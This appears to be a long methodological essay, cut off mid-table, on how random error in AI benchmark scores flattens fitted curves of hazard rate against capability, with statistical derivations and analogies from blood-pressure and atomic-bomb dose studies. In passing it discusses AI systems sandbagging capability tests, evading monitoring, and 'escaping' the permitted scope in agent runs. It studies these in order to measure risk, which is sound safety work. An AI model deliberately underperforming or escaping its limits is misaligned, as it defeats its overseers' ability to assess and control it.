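# Measurement error in AI capability scores and attenuated estimates of how risk rises with capability

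## Capability scores, hazard rates and the slope between them

AI risk modelling is the attempt to estimate how often AI systems will cause harm and how severe the harm will be. Many of these estimates depend on the relationship between how capable a system is and how often it takes harmful or unauthorised actions. Researchers measure capability by scoring systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. They count harmful or unauthorised actions in controlled tests or, less often, in real use. Fitting a curve to the two sets of measurements gives an expected rate of harm at any level of capability, including levels that no existing system has reached.

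Capability scores contain error, because a model's result on the same benchmark may change from one run to the next, with a new prompt, or with a larger computing budget. Random error in the variable on the horizontal axis of a regression makes the fitted line too flat, an effect called attenuation. If attenuation affects curves of risk against capability, they understate how fast risk rises and make the most capable systems look safer than they are. No published study appears to have corrected a regression of AI risk on capability for this error. In the closest work, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) relates the prices of AI services to estimates of model capability and compares three ways of treating the error in those estimates. The standard errors ranged from 0.033 to 3.337 across its 782 models.

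### Why modellers index risk to capability

The alternative, measuring the hazard of every new model directly, is hard because leading laboratories release new models every few weeks or months, as Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) point out in *Frontier Lag*. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) regard red-teaming and uplift studies as the most comprehensive direct evidence. In red-teaming, experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with and without AI help. Both are expensive, and both produce evidence about a single model that soon goes out of date. Benchmarks are cheap and run on almost any model. Once a modeller has mapped benchmark results to risk, they can estimate a new model's risk from its benchmark results alone.

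Some decisions also come before the model exists. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to compare their risk estimates with tiers of acceptable risk. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, these tiers must be measurable, based on model capabilities and set in advance, so that a developer cannot adjust its tolerance just before a release. Setting them requires a statement about levels of capability, which a test of one model does not provide.

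Rare events are another reason to fit a curve to many models. If a model does nothing wrong in 500 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.6%, which would mean thousands of incidents in a million runs. A fitted curve narrows that range by using the other models' results. The gravest outcomes cannot be measured directly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that loss of control over an AI system becomes fully observable only afterwards, when it may be too late to regain it.

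Researchers can estimate how risk rises with capability by running a regression across existing models, with a measured score and a measured rate of misbehaviour for each, or by asking experts. Attenuation is a problem only for the regression. Murray and colleagues wanted to write risk as a direct function of capability, but judged the links too complex and turned to experts. They take about five benchmark tasks of rising difficulty and ask, for each, how likely a given step of an attack would be to succeed if this were the hardest task the attacker's AI could solve. They then interpolate between the answers. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to hacking. It uses Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, for steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities,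 for steps that involve exploiting live systems. The question to experts specifies an imaginary system's capability exactly, so measurement error doesn't flatten the resulting curve. Error enters later, when someone uses a noisy score to place a real model on it.

Capability and risk are distinct in both curves. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, treats capabilities as sources of risk whose consequences depend on who uses the system, what defences it meets and where it operates. A slope estimated under one set of those conditions may not hold under another.

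### A dozen models and one line

In an invented example, a modeller tests twelve AI models. Each model takes a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, then performs 500 runs of an office task in which it could take an unauthorised action, such as suppressing a security warning. The benchmark scores range from 20 to 80 and average 50. The weakest model takes an unauthorised action in 5 of its 500 runs and the strongest in 70.

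The capability score, W, is the number the benchmark reports. It stands in for true capability, X, which is what the model can do on the tasks of interest and can't be observed directly. Truong and Koyejo base their textbook, *AI Measurement Science*, on this distinction, treating evaluation as inference about a system's hidden properties from its observed responses. The hazard rate is how often a harmful or unsanctioned event occurs per task, per run or per unit of time. Here it is 1% per run for the weakest model and 14% for the strongest. The risk slope, β, is the change in the hazard rate per unit of true capability.

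Modellers usually express that change on a log or log-odds scale. On a log scale equal steps are equal multiplications, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 5% to 10%. The log-odds scale applies the same idea to the odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%; by this measure, as Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, explain, the step from 33% to 50% is also about as large as the step from 1% to 2%. If p is the hazard rate, the relationship that the modeller is after is

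log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βX,

where α sets the general level of risk. Since X is out of reach, the regression uses W in its place. In the example the odds of an unsanctioned action rise about sixteenfold over 60 points of score, so they double every 15 points.

In a regression of this kind, each model is one dot. The 500 runs testing for misbehaviour determine the dot's height fairly well, but its horizontal position comes from a single capability score. If that score is five points too high, the dot sits five points too far to the right, and another 5,000 runs would not correct the error.

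Huang and colleagues used the same design. They ran thirteen models through 400 simulated test cases each and found a correlation of 0.84 between a composite risk score and the models' average failure rates. Despite the 5,200 test cases, the correlation is based on only thirteen data points, one per model. The horizontal axis was also broader than capability, because the composite multiplies scores for misaligned motives, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring. Capability alone did not account for the differences in failure rate. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro although they performed at similar levels, so models can lie far from the line even when every score is exact.

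The unit of the hazard rate matters as well. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models a run as a series of attempts. Each attempt ends the run in authorised completion, in a safe stop or in an "escape", meaning an action with effects outside the permitted scope; otherwise the run goes on. Let e be the chance that an attempt ends in escape, given that the run is still going, and h the chance that it ends the run in any way. If both stay constant, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

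(e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

Bouke works through a case with ten attempts, no safe stops, and equal chances of escape and completion. When each chance is 1% per attempt, 9.2% of runs end in escape; when each is 10%, 44.6% do. The tenfold difference per attempt shrinks to less than fivefold per run because a run that ends early leaves no further chances to escape. If the agent with the higher escape rate were also more capable, a slope fitted to per-run rates would be shallower than one fitted to per-attempt rates, even without measurement error. A modeller has to check that every model faced the same task, the same limit on attempts and the same way of counting before attributing a shallow slope to measurement error.

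### True capability needs a standard

A model's "true capability" varies with how hard someone tries to get it to perform, including the prompt, the tools and the amount of computation it may use. Evaluators call this effort elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of computation alone in *More compute, more capability*. The paper reports time horizons, here the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. On a set of hacking tasks, the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours when each attempt could use 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and about 14 hours with 50 million tokens.

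Which figure is correct depends on the token limit chosen as the standard. The 2-hour result is too low by a factor of seven if the standard is 50 million tokens, but correct apart from ordinary noise if it is 2.5 million. AISI used the lower limit in earlier work because success rates on the test suite were otherwise too high to calculate a horizon, though it acknowledged that this limit understates what models can do.

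The scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools, is another setting besides computation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which tests five models on the GAIA benchmark, argues that published scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold allows. Gringras and Salahshoor go further, arguing that a statement about capability that leaves out how it was elicited is really a statement about a testing configuration.

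True capability has to mean what a model can do on the tasks of interest under a stated standard of full elicitation. The error in a score is the difference between that score and the one the model would get under that standard. The right standard depends on the hazard. Someone modelling attacks by a well-funded hacking group should assume a large computing budget, while someone modelling an office assistant with a fixed computing allowance should probably assume that allowance. The slope also depends on the scale chosen for capability, such as benchmark points or doublings of the time horizon, and a relationship that is linear on one scale can be curved on the other.

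### The argument that risk is understated

With these terms in place, the case for worrying about attenuation has four premises.

1. Capability scores contain error. The score equals true capability plus some error: W = X + U.
2. The error is independent of true capability. Strong models are no more likely than weak ones to get a score that is too high or too low.
3. The error is independent of the hazard outcome. Among models with the same true capability, those with inflated scores misbehave neither more nor less than the rest.
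4. The slope that the modeller wants is the slope in true capability, as opposed to the slope in the score.

Therefore the fitted slope is too shallow, and predictions from it understate risk at high capability.

Statisticians call random error classical if it averages zero and meets both independence conditions. Classical error in the capability scores flattens the line. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) explains that this happens because the error stretches the data horizontally but not vertically. Random error in the outcome adds scatter but leaves the slope unbiased.

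Even modest flattening of the slope can substantially understate the risk from the most capable models. Suppose that noise has reduced the slope in the twelve-model example by a fifth, so that the odds of an unsanctioned action really double every 12 points of true capability instead of every 15. The true and fitted lines cross near the middle of the data, at a score of 50 and a hazard rate of about 4%. For a new model with a true capability of 95, the fitted line predicts unsanctioned actions in 24% of runs, but the true rate is 35%. For weak models, the fitted line slightly overstates the risk.

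The conclusion also rests on the unstated assumption that risk rises with capability. Attenuation biases a slope toward zero whether it is positive or negative, so if misbehaviour falls as models improve, a flattened line overstates the risk from the most capable ones. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports both patterns in comparisons of larger and smaller models from the same family. In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the larger model behaved unsafely in 12.5% of cases where the smaller one had been safe. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one failed, and worse in only 1.2%.

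The sections below test each premise, and there are reasons to doubt all of them except the claim that scores contain error. A cap on computation cuts off the longest tasks first, so it probably lowers the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones, which would make the error depend on true capability. A model that deliberately underperforms on capability tests may also misbehave elsewhere, which would make the error correlate with the hazard outcome. A regulator who will see only the next model's noisy score on the same benchmark may be better served by the attenuated slope on the score than by the slope on true capability.

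## Why random noise in the score flattens the slope

Attenuation follows from the way a regression calculates its slope. Suppose that the outcome Y, for instance the log of a model's hazard rate, rises in a straight line with true capability:

Y = α + βX + ε,

where ε stands for everything apart from capability that makes one model more hazardous than another. The modeller has only the score, W = X + U, and fits a line to Y and W by least squares, the usual method, which keeps the squared vertical distances between the dots and the line as small as possible. The slope of that line is the covariance of Y and W, a measure of how far the two vary together, divided by the variance of W:

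fitted slope = cov(Y, W) / var(W).

Substituting for Y and W splits the covariance into four terms:

cov(Y, W) = β var(X) + β cov(X, U) + cov(ε, X) + cov(ε, U).

The two independence conditions for classical error make cov(X, U) and cov(ε, U) zero. Any regression of this kind, with or without noise, also assumes that cov(ε, X) is zero, meaning that nothing else that drives the hazard varies systematically with capability. That leaves β var(X), which is what the covariance would have been with perfect scores. But the noise has raised the variance in the denominator from var(X) to var(X) + var(U). With enough models, the fitted slope therefore settles at

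λβ, where λ = var(X) / (var(X) + var(U)).

The statisticians Carroll and Ruppert (2002), who give this derivation in their course notes on measurement error, call λ the reliability ratio. It is the share of the variance in scores across models that reflects true differences in capability, and it depends only on the size of the noise relative to the true spread. If the standard deviation of the noise is a tenth of that of true capability, the slope shrinks by about 1%. If it is a third, the slope shrinks by about 10%, and if the two are equal, the slope halves.

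The reliability ratio is also the correlation to expect between two independent scores for the same set of models. The correlation between the score and true capability is its square root, as Edgerton and Jochumzen (2003), in *Estimation in Binary Choice Models with Measurement Errors*, point out. A benchmark can therefore track capability closely and still flatten the slope a good deal. One that correlates with true capability at 0.84 has a λ of 0.7, so the fitted slope is 30% too shallow. (If the modeller first rescales the scores to a standard deviation of one, the slope shrinks by √λ instead, as Jerzak and Jessee (2026), in *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors*, show.)

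### Why only horizontal noise matters, and why more models don't help

The flattening is easiest to see at the extremes. Models with very high scores are probably strong and those with very low scores are probably weak, but noise has probably also raised the high scores and lowered the low ones.

In the earlier example of twelve models, with scores from 20 to 80 and an average of 50, suppose that λ is 0.8 and that true capability is normally distributed. The best guess for true capability is then 74 for the model that scored 80 and 26 for the model that scored 20. The difference in their hazard rates reflects a 48-point gap in capability, but the regression uses the 60-point gap in their scores. Dividing the same rise in hazard by 60 instead of 48 gives a slope that is 0.8 times the true one.

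Noise in the outcome does not flatten the slope. If a model happens to misbehave unusually often during testing, its dot moves up. At any given score, some dots are too high and others too low, but these errors cancel out on average because luck in the hazard test is unrelated to the score. In the algebra, noise in Y is uncorrelated with W, so it adds nothing to the covariance, and it doesn't enter the denominator.

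Testing more models makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it closer to the truth. In a simulation, Carroll and Ruppert draw 50 data points with a true slope of 1 and a reliability ratio of 0.5. The fitted slope tends to 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.65. With 5,000 data points, the interval would narrow to about 0.48 to 0.52 and still exclude the true slope. More flexible statistical methods do not help. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* trained a neural network with over 4,000 adjustable parameters on noisy inputs, and its predictions shrank toward the average by the same factor as those of a straight-line fit.

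A test of whether the slope is zero remains valid, since λβ is zero only when β is, but it loses power. The variance around the line grows by (1 − λ)β² var(X), because differences in capability that the score misses become unexplained variation. If the correlation between true capability and log hazard is 0.7, a modeller with perfect scores would need about 14 models for an 80% chance of detecting the relationship at the usual 5% significance level. With λ = 0.7, the modeller would need about 21. Comparisons of AI models often include only a dozen or so, so a non-significant slope is weak evidence that capability and risk are unrelated.

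Correlation coefficients differ from slopes in that noise in either variable weakens them. Charles Spearman described this problem in 1904 and proposed correcting it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two variables' reliability ratios. An early textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, derives the same weakening and notes that more observations do not remove it.

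Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between a composite risk score and failure rates in thirteen models. If both measures had a reliability ratio of 0.9, Spearman's correction would raise the correlation to about 0.93. If both ratios were 0.8, it would raise it to 1.05, which is impossible. With measures that noisy, a correlation as high as 0.84 could only have come from chance or from errors common to both.

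### A hazard that rises exponentially

As a running example, take a population of AI models whose true capability is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so that one unit is one standard deviation. The log of the hazard rate is

ln(0.001) + 1.0·X.

A model of average capability causes a harmful event in one in 1,000 runs, and each extra unit of capability multiplies that rate by e (about 2.7). The scores contain classical, normally distributed error, and λ is 0.7.

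A modeller who knew each model's hazard rate could fit a straight line to the logs of the rates and get a slope of 0.7. But the modeller has only counts of events. An average model has about a 61% chance of producing no events in 500 runs, and zero has no logarithm. The usual solution is Poisson regression, which fits the log of the expected count without taking the log of any observed count.

To find what that regression estimates, consider all the models with a given score W. Their true capabilities are normally distributed around 0.7W with a variance of 1 − λ, or 0.3. The average of e^(βX) over a normal distribution is e raised to the power of β times the mean plus β²/2 times the variance, so the average hazard at that score is

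0.001 × exp(0.7W + 0.15).

Log hazard still rises in a straight line with score, with a slope of exactly λβ = 0.7 and an intercept that is higher by β²(1 − λ)/2 = 0.15. The intercept rises because the hazard curve bends upward, so among models with the same score, those that are stronger than they look raise the average hazard more than the weaker ones lower it. Wada and Kurosawa (2022), in *The naïve estimator of a Poisson regression model with measurement errors*, derive the general result for Poisson regression, which reduces to these two expressions when capability and error are both normal.

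The table compares the true hazard with the rate a modeller would predict by treating the fitted curve as if it described true capability.

| True capability (standard deviations from average) | True events per 10,000 runs | Predicted events per 10,000 runs | Predicted ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.12 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 27.2 | 23.4 | 0.86 |
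| 2 | 73.9 | 47.1 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 200.9 | 94.9 | 0.47 |

The curves cross half a standard deviation above the average. Beyond that point the prediction is too low, and the shortfall grows with capability.

This result depends on the true scores being normally distributed. Wada and Kurosawa also derive a formula for a true predictor that follows a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail. With the same variance as in the running example (shape 4, rate 2) and the same normal error, their formula gives a slope of 0.89, although λ is still 0.7. If the long tail is at the bottom instead, with a few very weak models and many strong ones, the slope falls to 0.55. The slopes differ because Poisson regression gives most weight to the models with the most events, which are the most capable ones, and noise flattens the slope less when those models are widely spread than when they are bunched together.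 If a straight line is fitted to log hazards by least squares, noise multiplies the slope by λ whatever the shape of the distribution.

### Adding other predictors

Modellers often add a second predictor to a regression, such as a model's release date, to separate its effect from that of capability. If the second predictor is correlated with capability, the attenuation gets worse. The regression then estimates the slope from the differences in capability that release date can't account for. These are smaller than the original differences, but the noise is as large as before. Carroll and Ruppert give the new factor as

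λ₁ = var(X|Z) / (var(X|Z) + var(U)),

where var(X|Z) is the variance in true capability left over once the second predictor, Z, is known. Suppose that release date accounts for half of the variance in capability in the running example. The fitted slope then drops from 0.70 to 0.54.

The noise also biases the coefficient on release date. Even if release date has no effect of its own, the regression would estimate that each standard deviation raises the log hazard by about 0.33, which means a 39% higher hazard. Newer models tend to be more capable, so the coefficient on release date absorbs part of the effect of capability that the noisy score misses. A modeller could easily mistake this for evidence that recent training methods make models more dangerous at a given level of capability. This is one reason *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational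 research* warns against assuming that measurement error always shrinks effects.

Noise in the capability score can also create a false association between two hazards. Pierce, Preston and colleagues (1991) observe in *Allowing for Dose-Estimation Errors for the A-Bomb Survivor Data* that random errors in estimated radiation doses create false associations between different effects of radiation, which make people seem to vary more in their sensitivity than they do. Likewise, an AI model whose capability score is too low would seem surprisingly prone, for its score, to every hazard that rises with capability.

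Suppose two hazards both follow the running example, and each also varies for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 0.3 on the log scale. The two would still have a correlation of 0.5 after adjustment for the score. This correlation could look like evidence that some models have a general disposition to misbehave, even though it arises only because the scores measure capability imperfectly.

### Logistic and probit curves

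An exponentially rising curve eventually passes 100%, so modellers of common hazards use logistic regression, which models the log-odds and so fits an S-shaped curve to the probability. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, the bias in a logistic regression has no exact formula, but λ approximates it well when the predictor's effect is small to moderate or the measurement error is small.

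A probit curve is nearly the same shape and easier to analyse. It treats each run as a contest between a propensity, α + βX, and random influences with a variance of 1. The event happens when the sum is above zero. If the modeller has only the score, the differences in capability that it misses join the random influences and raise their variance to 1 + β²(1 − λ)var(X). Probit regression always sets this variance to 1, so it has to shrink its coefficients to compensate. When capability and error are normal, the fitted slope is

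λβ / √(1 + β²(1 − λ)var(X)).

With β = 1 and λ = 0.7, the estimated slope is 0.61 instead of 0.70, because the square root flattens it more than λ alone would.

For logistic curves, dividing the added variance by about 2.9 gives a good approximation, because the random influences behind a logistic curve are more spread out. When λ is 0.7, a log-odds slope of 1 falls to about 0.67. The extra flattening is greater for steeper curves. At the same λ, a slope of 3, which multiplies the odds by 20 for each standard deviation of capability, falls to about 1.5, half its true value.

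This extra flattening matters only when the hazard is common. At rates of a few per cent or less, the log-odds are almost identical to the log of the rate, so a logistic regression on the running example would give a slope very close to 0.7. For an action whose rate ranges from 5% to 95% across models, dividing the fitted slope by λ would correct only part of the bias.

### Scales on which the error is not additive

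All of these results assume that the noise adds to the score and has the same variance at every level of capability. This doesn't hold for some measures, such as time horizons, which are more likely to be wrong by some percentage than by a fixed number of minutes. Taking the logarithm turns a multiplicative error into an additive one, so a modeller who uses log time horizons can still apply the formula for λ.

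On the original scale, multiplicative error changes the shape of the curve as well as its steepness. *The Effect of Random Error in Exposure Measurement* (2005) considers risks proportional to some power of exposure, where exposure and error are both log-normal (their logarithms are normally distributed). The observed risk is then proportional to a lower power of measured exposure. If a hazard were truly proportional to the time horizon and λ on the log scale were 0.7, a model with a measured horizon ten times longer would show only five times the hazard. The curve would seem to level off, so a modeller might conclude that further gains in capability add less and less risk. The curve would also exaggerate the risk from very weak models.

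Simulation studies of air pollution have found other distortions. *Model misspecification, measurement error, and apparent supralinearity in the concentration-response relationship* found that death rates could falsely appear to level off when errors were larger in more polluted areas, though errors of only 5% rarely had much effect. *A simulation-based assessment of the ability to detect thresholds* examined a risk that starts to rise only above a certain pollution level, and found that noise made this threshold harder to detect and shifted its estimated position. If an AI hazard appeared only once models could complete some critical step, noisy scores would make the jump in risk look like a gradual slope.

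When a benchmark is scored from 0 to 100%, the amount of noise in a model's score changes near both ends of the scale. On a test of 100 independent tasks, the standard error from the limited number of tasks is 5 percentage points for a model that solves half of them, but only 2.2 points for one that solves 95%. Converting the scores to log-odds reverses the pattern, giving a standard error of 0.20 for the weaker model and 0.46 for the stronger one. A single value of var(U) therefore can't describe the noise for all models on either scale.

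A ceiling also compresses the differences between strong models, because scores can't exceed 100%. True capability and error are then negatively correlated, which violates the assumption that made cov(X, U) zero. Edgerton and Jochumzen extend their method to errors of this type, which they expect in data such as self-reported incomes.

Suppose that the score rises by only 0.8 for each one-unit rise in true capability, that true capability has a variance of 1, and that the remaining noise in the score has a variance of 0.2. The fitted slope is then 0.8/(0.64 + 0.2), or 95% of the true slope, because compressing the scores steepens the line almost as much as the noise flattens it. If the noise had a variance of 0.1, the fitted slope would be 8% too steep. Scores can be compressed in this way on a benchmark where the best models are close to the maximum, which could make risk seem to rise faster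 with capability than it does.

### Corrections in medicine and radiation research

For decades, researchers in other fields have corrected risk curves for attenuation. The best-known case is blood pressure. A person's blood pressure varies from day to day, so a single reading is a noisy measure of their usual pressure. In *Blood pressure, stroke, and coronary heart disease* (1990), MacMahon and colleagues combined nine studies that had followed 420,000 people for an average of ten years, during which 843 had strokes and 4,856 developed coronary heart disease. Earlier analyses had related these events to a single initial measurement of diastolic pressure, the lower of the two numbers in a reading.

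Correcting for random fluctuations made the associations about 60% stronger, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.63. After correction, a lasting difference of 5 mm Hg in usual blood pressure was associated with at least 34% fewer strokes; the uncorrected estimate would have been about 23%.

The correction was much smaller for survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki atomic bombs. Researchers estimated each survivor's radiation dose from information such as location and shielding during the explosion, but survivors didn't always remember exactly where they had been. Pierce, Stram and Vaeth (1989) calculated in *Allowing for random errors in radiation exposure estimates* that the increase in cancer deaths per unit of dose was about 5–15% greater than in uncorrected analyses. Leaving out survivors with extremely high estimated doses lowered the top of that range to about 10%.

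They gave a range because they knew little about the size of the errors and tried several plausible assumptions. Their method lowers the estimated doses, even though the estimates for people who received a given dose are not too high on average. Pierce and colleagues stress the difference between the spread of estimates among people with the same true dose and the spread of true doses among people with the same estimate. This difference is also why the model that scored 80 in the earlier example probably had a true capability of 74.

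Some of the errors in the survivors' doses may not flatten the slope. With Berkson error, true values scatter around the recorded one. *A generalisation of the method of regression calibration* gives the example of a radiotherapy machine, whose actual doses vary around the setting on its dial. In a linear regression, Berkson error leaves the slope unbiased because the recorded values are no more spread out than the true ones. Something similar would happen if a modeller gave every customised version of an AI model the average score of its family, provided that the average was accurate.

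Pierce, Væth and Cologne (2008), in *Allowance for Random Dose Estimation Errors in Atomic Bomb Survivor Studies*, revised the earlier correction to allow for both classical and Berkson error. They found signs of somewhat larger errors than previously assumed, but the estimates of cancer risk changed little across the plausible range. Researchers at the Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF), the Japanese–American organisation that studies the survivors, later tried a Bayesian method, and *Lifetime mortality risk from cancer and circulatory disease* (2019) reports that the resulting risk estimates were not substantially different from those of the conventional correction. The correction has become routine. According to *Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure*, most of the survivor datasets RERF has recently made public contain doses already adjusted for error.

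The blood-pressure correction was at least four times as large as the radiation correction, mainly because random error made up a larger share of the differences between people. The λ of 0.7 in the running example would require a 43% correction, which is closer to the blood-pressure figure.

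## How noisy capability scores are

The running example assumed a λ of 0.7. In practice, λ depends on both the benchmark and the models in the sample. The same benchmark can give an almost unbiased slope for a sample that ranges from small open models to the best commercial ones, but a much flatter slope for the best commercial models alone.

The error in a score has at least five sources:

- Run-to-run variance is the variation in a score when the same model repeats the same evaluation under the same settings.
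- Question-sampling error arises because a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Another set, equally good, would give a somewhat different score.
- Prompt sensitivity is the variation in a score when someone rewords or reformats the tasks without changing their meaning.
- Grader error is the difference between the marks that an automated grader, often another language model, gives and the marks that the answers deserve.
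- Infrastructure error comes from the systems that run the test, for example when a web service responds too slowly or a simulated computer crashes.

A score can also be too low because the evaluator gave the model too little computation or poor tools, but these errors are not random.

### Repeated runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that uses automated tests to check each repair. They ran three open-weight models (which anyone can download) with two scaffolds and two randomness settings. Each of the twelve combinations attempted the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

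The lowest and highest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% with one scaffold, but its individual runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Most published scores come from a single run.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores more consistent. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, so at zero the model should in theory give the same answer every time. At that setting, Qwen3-32B's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, and their standard deviation rose from 1.4 to 1.8 points. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the way servers group requests still differ between runs, and these small differences grow. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of the text and then tried different strategies.

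DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the outcome varied between attempts on more than a third of the tasks.

None of these is a frontier model of late 2026, but run-to-run variance follows a pattern that makes it possible to estimate the noise for other models. Tasks that a model always solves or always fails add no noise, and tasks that it solves half the time add the most. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that one simple distribution of success rates across questions fits most benchmarks. For a model that solves a share p of N tasks, it implies a run-to-run variance of

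p(1 − p) / (2N).

For DeepSWE-preview, this gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same as Bjarnason and colleagues observed. For a stronger model that solved 90% of the 500 tasks, it would give just under 1 point.

Suppose the only error is run-to-run variation with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, λ is 225 / (225 + 2.25), or 0.99, and the estimated slope is 1% too shallow. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, λ is 9 / (9 + 2.25), or 0.80, and the estimated slope is 20% too shallow.

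The spread of models' scores can be wide or narrow. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six benchmarks. The models' average scores had a standard deviation of about 22 points, but the top five all scored between 83% and 87%.

A modeller sees only the scores, whose spread already includes the noise, and so estimates λ as 1 minus the noise variance divided by the variance of the scores. If the observed standard deviation is 3 points, λ is 0.75, rather than the 0.80 it would be if 3 points were the standard deviation of true capability.

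### The choice of questions

Wang separates "prediction noise", which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating a test measures only prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the two kinds of noise together give a standard error of 4 points for a model that solves half the problems.

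Much of the data noise has no effect on the slope. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually hard questions, the scores of all the models fall. A fall of four points for every model moves every dot four points to the left, and the fitted line moves with them without changing its steepness. The error in a model's score is therefore best written as

U = C + S,

where C is the same for every model in the sample and S is specific to one model. Only S adds to the spread of the scores, so

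λ = var(X) / (var(X) + var(S)).

The shared part of the error still shifts the line sideways. This doesn't affect the prediction for the next model if it takes the same test, but the prediction will be wrong if the test is easier or harder.

Wang's comparisons of pairs of models show how large S is. When two models each take HumanEval once, on different questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 6 points. If both answer the same questions, the standard error falls to 4 points because the error the models share cancels. Averaging over many runs reduces it to 1 or 2 points, which comes from questions that suit one model better than the other. Dividing by √2 gives an error per model of 2.8 points for a single run on shared questions and 0.7 to 1.4 points after averaging, so most of S is run-to-run noise.

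The same holds on most of the benchmarks Wang examined. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the data noise that remained between two models was typically less than half the prediction noise. For SWE-bench Verified, Wang's rule of thumb gives a model-specific error of about 1.6 points for a single run at 50% accuracy, close to the 1.5 points from repeated runs alone. Allowing for the choice of questions therefore hardly changes the values of 0.99 and 0.80. Wang suggests that the questions affect models alike because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. A model with an unusual design or training set might share less of the error.

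The intraclass correlation, another measure of noise, is easy to confuse with λ. It is the share of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers that lies between questions rather than between attempts at the same question. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) used up to 64 attempts per question and found values of 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests the ability to find and combine information from several documents, and 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests general assistants.

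These figures compare questions with one another, whereas λ compares models, so a model with a higher correlation can still have a less steady score. On the hardest level of GAIA, which has only 26 questions, GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.63 and GPT-4o 0.30, but the implied run-to-run standard deviation was 5.9 points for GPT-5's score and 4.1 points for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's score is steadier because it nearly always fails, averaging 6.6% against 44.2% for GPT-5. Both errors are small compared with the gap of almost 38 points between these models, but large compared with the gap between two leading models.

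### Rewording the questions

Prompt sensitivity also has a part shared across models and a part specific to each model, and published studies can seem to disagree because they measure different mixtures of the two.

Lunardi and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Scores generally fell. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases, five did about as well and one did better. But the order of the models hardly changed. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs of models kept their order. If the scores were normally distributed, a τ of 0.9 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.99 and a λ of about 0.98, so paraphrasing would barely flatten the slope in a sample of models this varied.

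*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This need not contradict the result of Lunardi and colleagues, because one swap between two neighbours is enough to alter a ranking. With 34 models, a τ of 0.9 allows up to 28 of the 561 pairs to swap order, so their rankings may well have changed by this criterion too. Swaps between models with nearly equal scores have little effect on a slope fitted to a wide sample.

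The size of the score changes is more informative than the rankings. Romanou and colleagues altered prompts without changing their meaning. They introduced typing errors and odd spacing, added extra characters such as quotation marks and blank lines, and had a language model paraphrase the text. The table gives the largest fall in accuracy from each kind of alteration, averaged over six benchmarks.

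| Model | Typing errors and spacing (points) | Padding (points) | Paraphrasing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |
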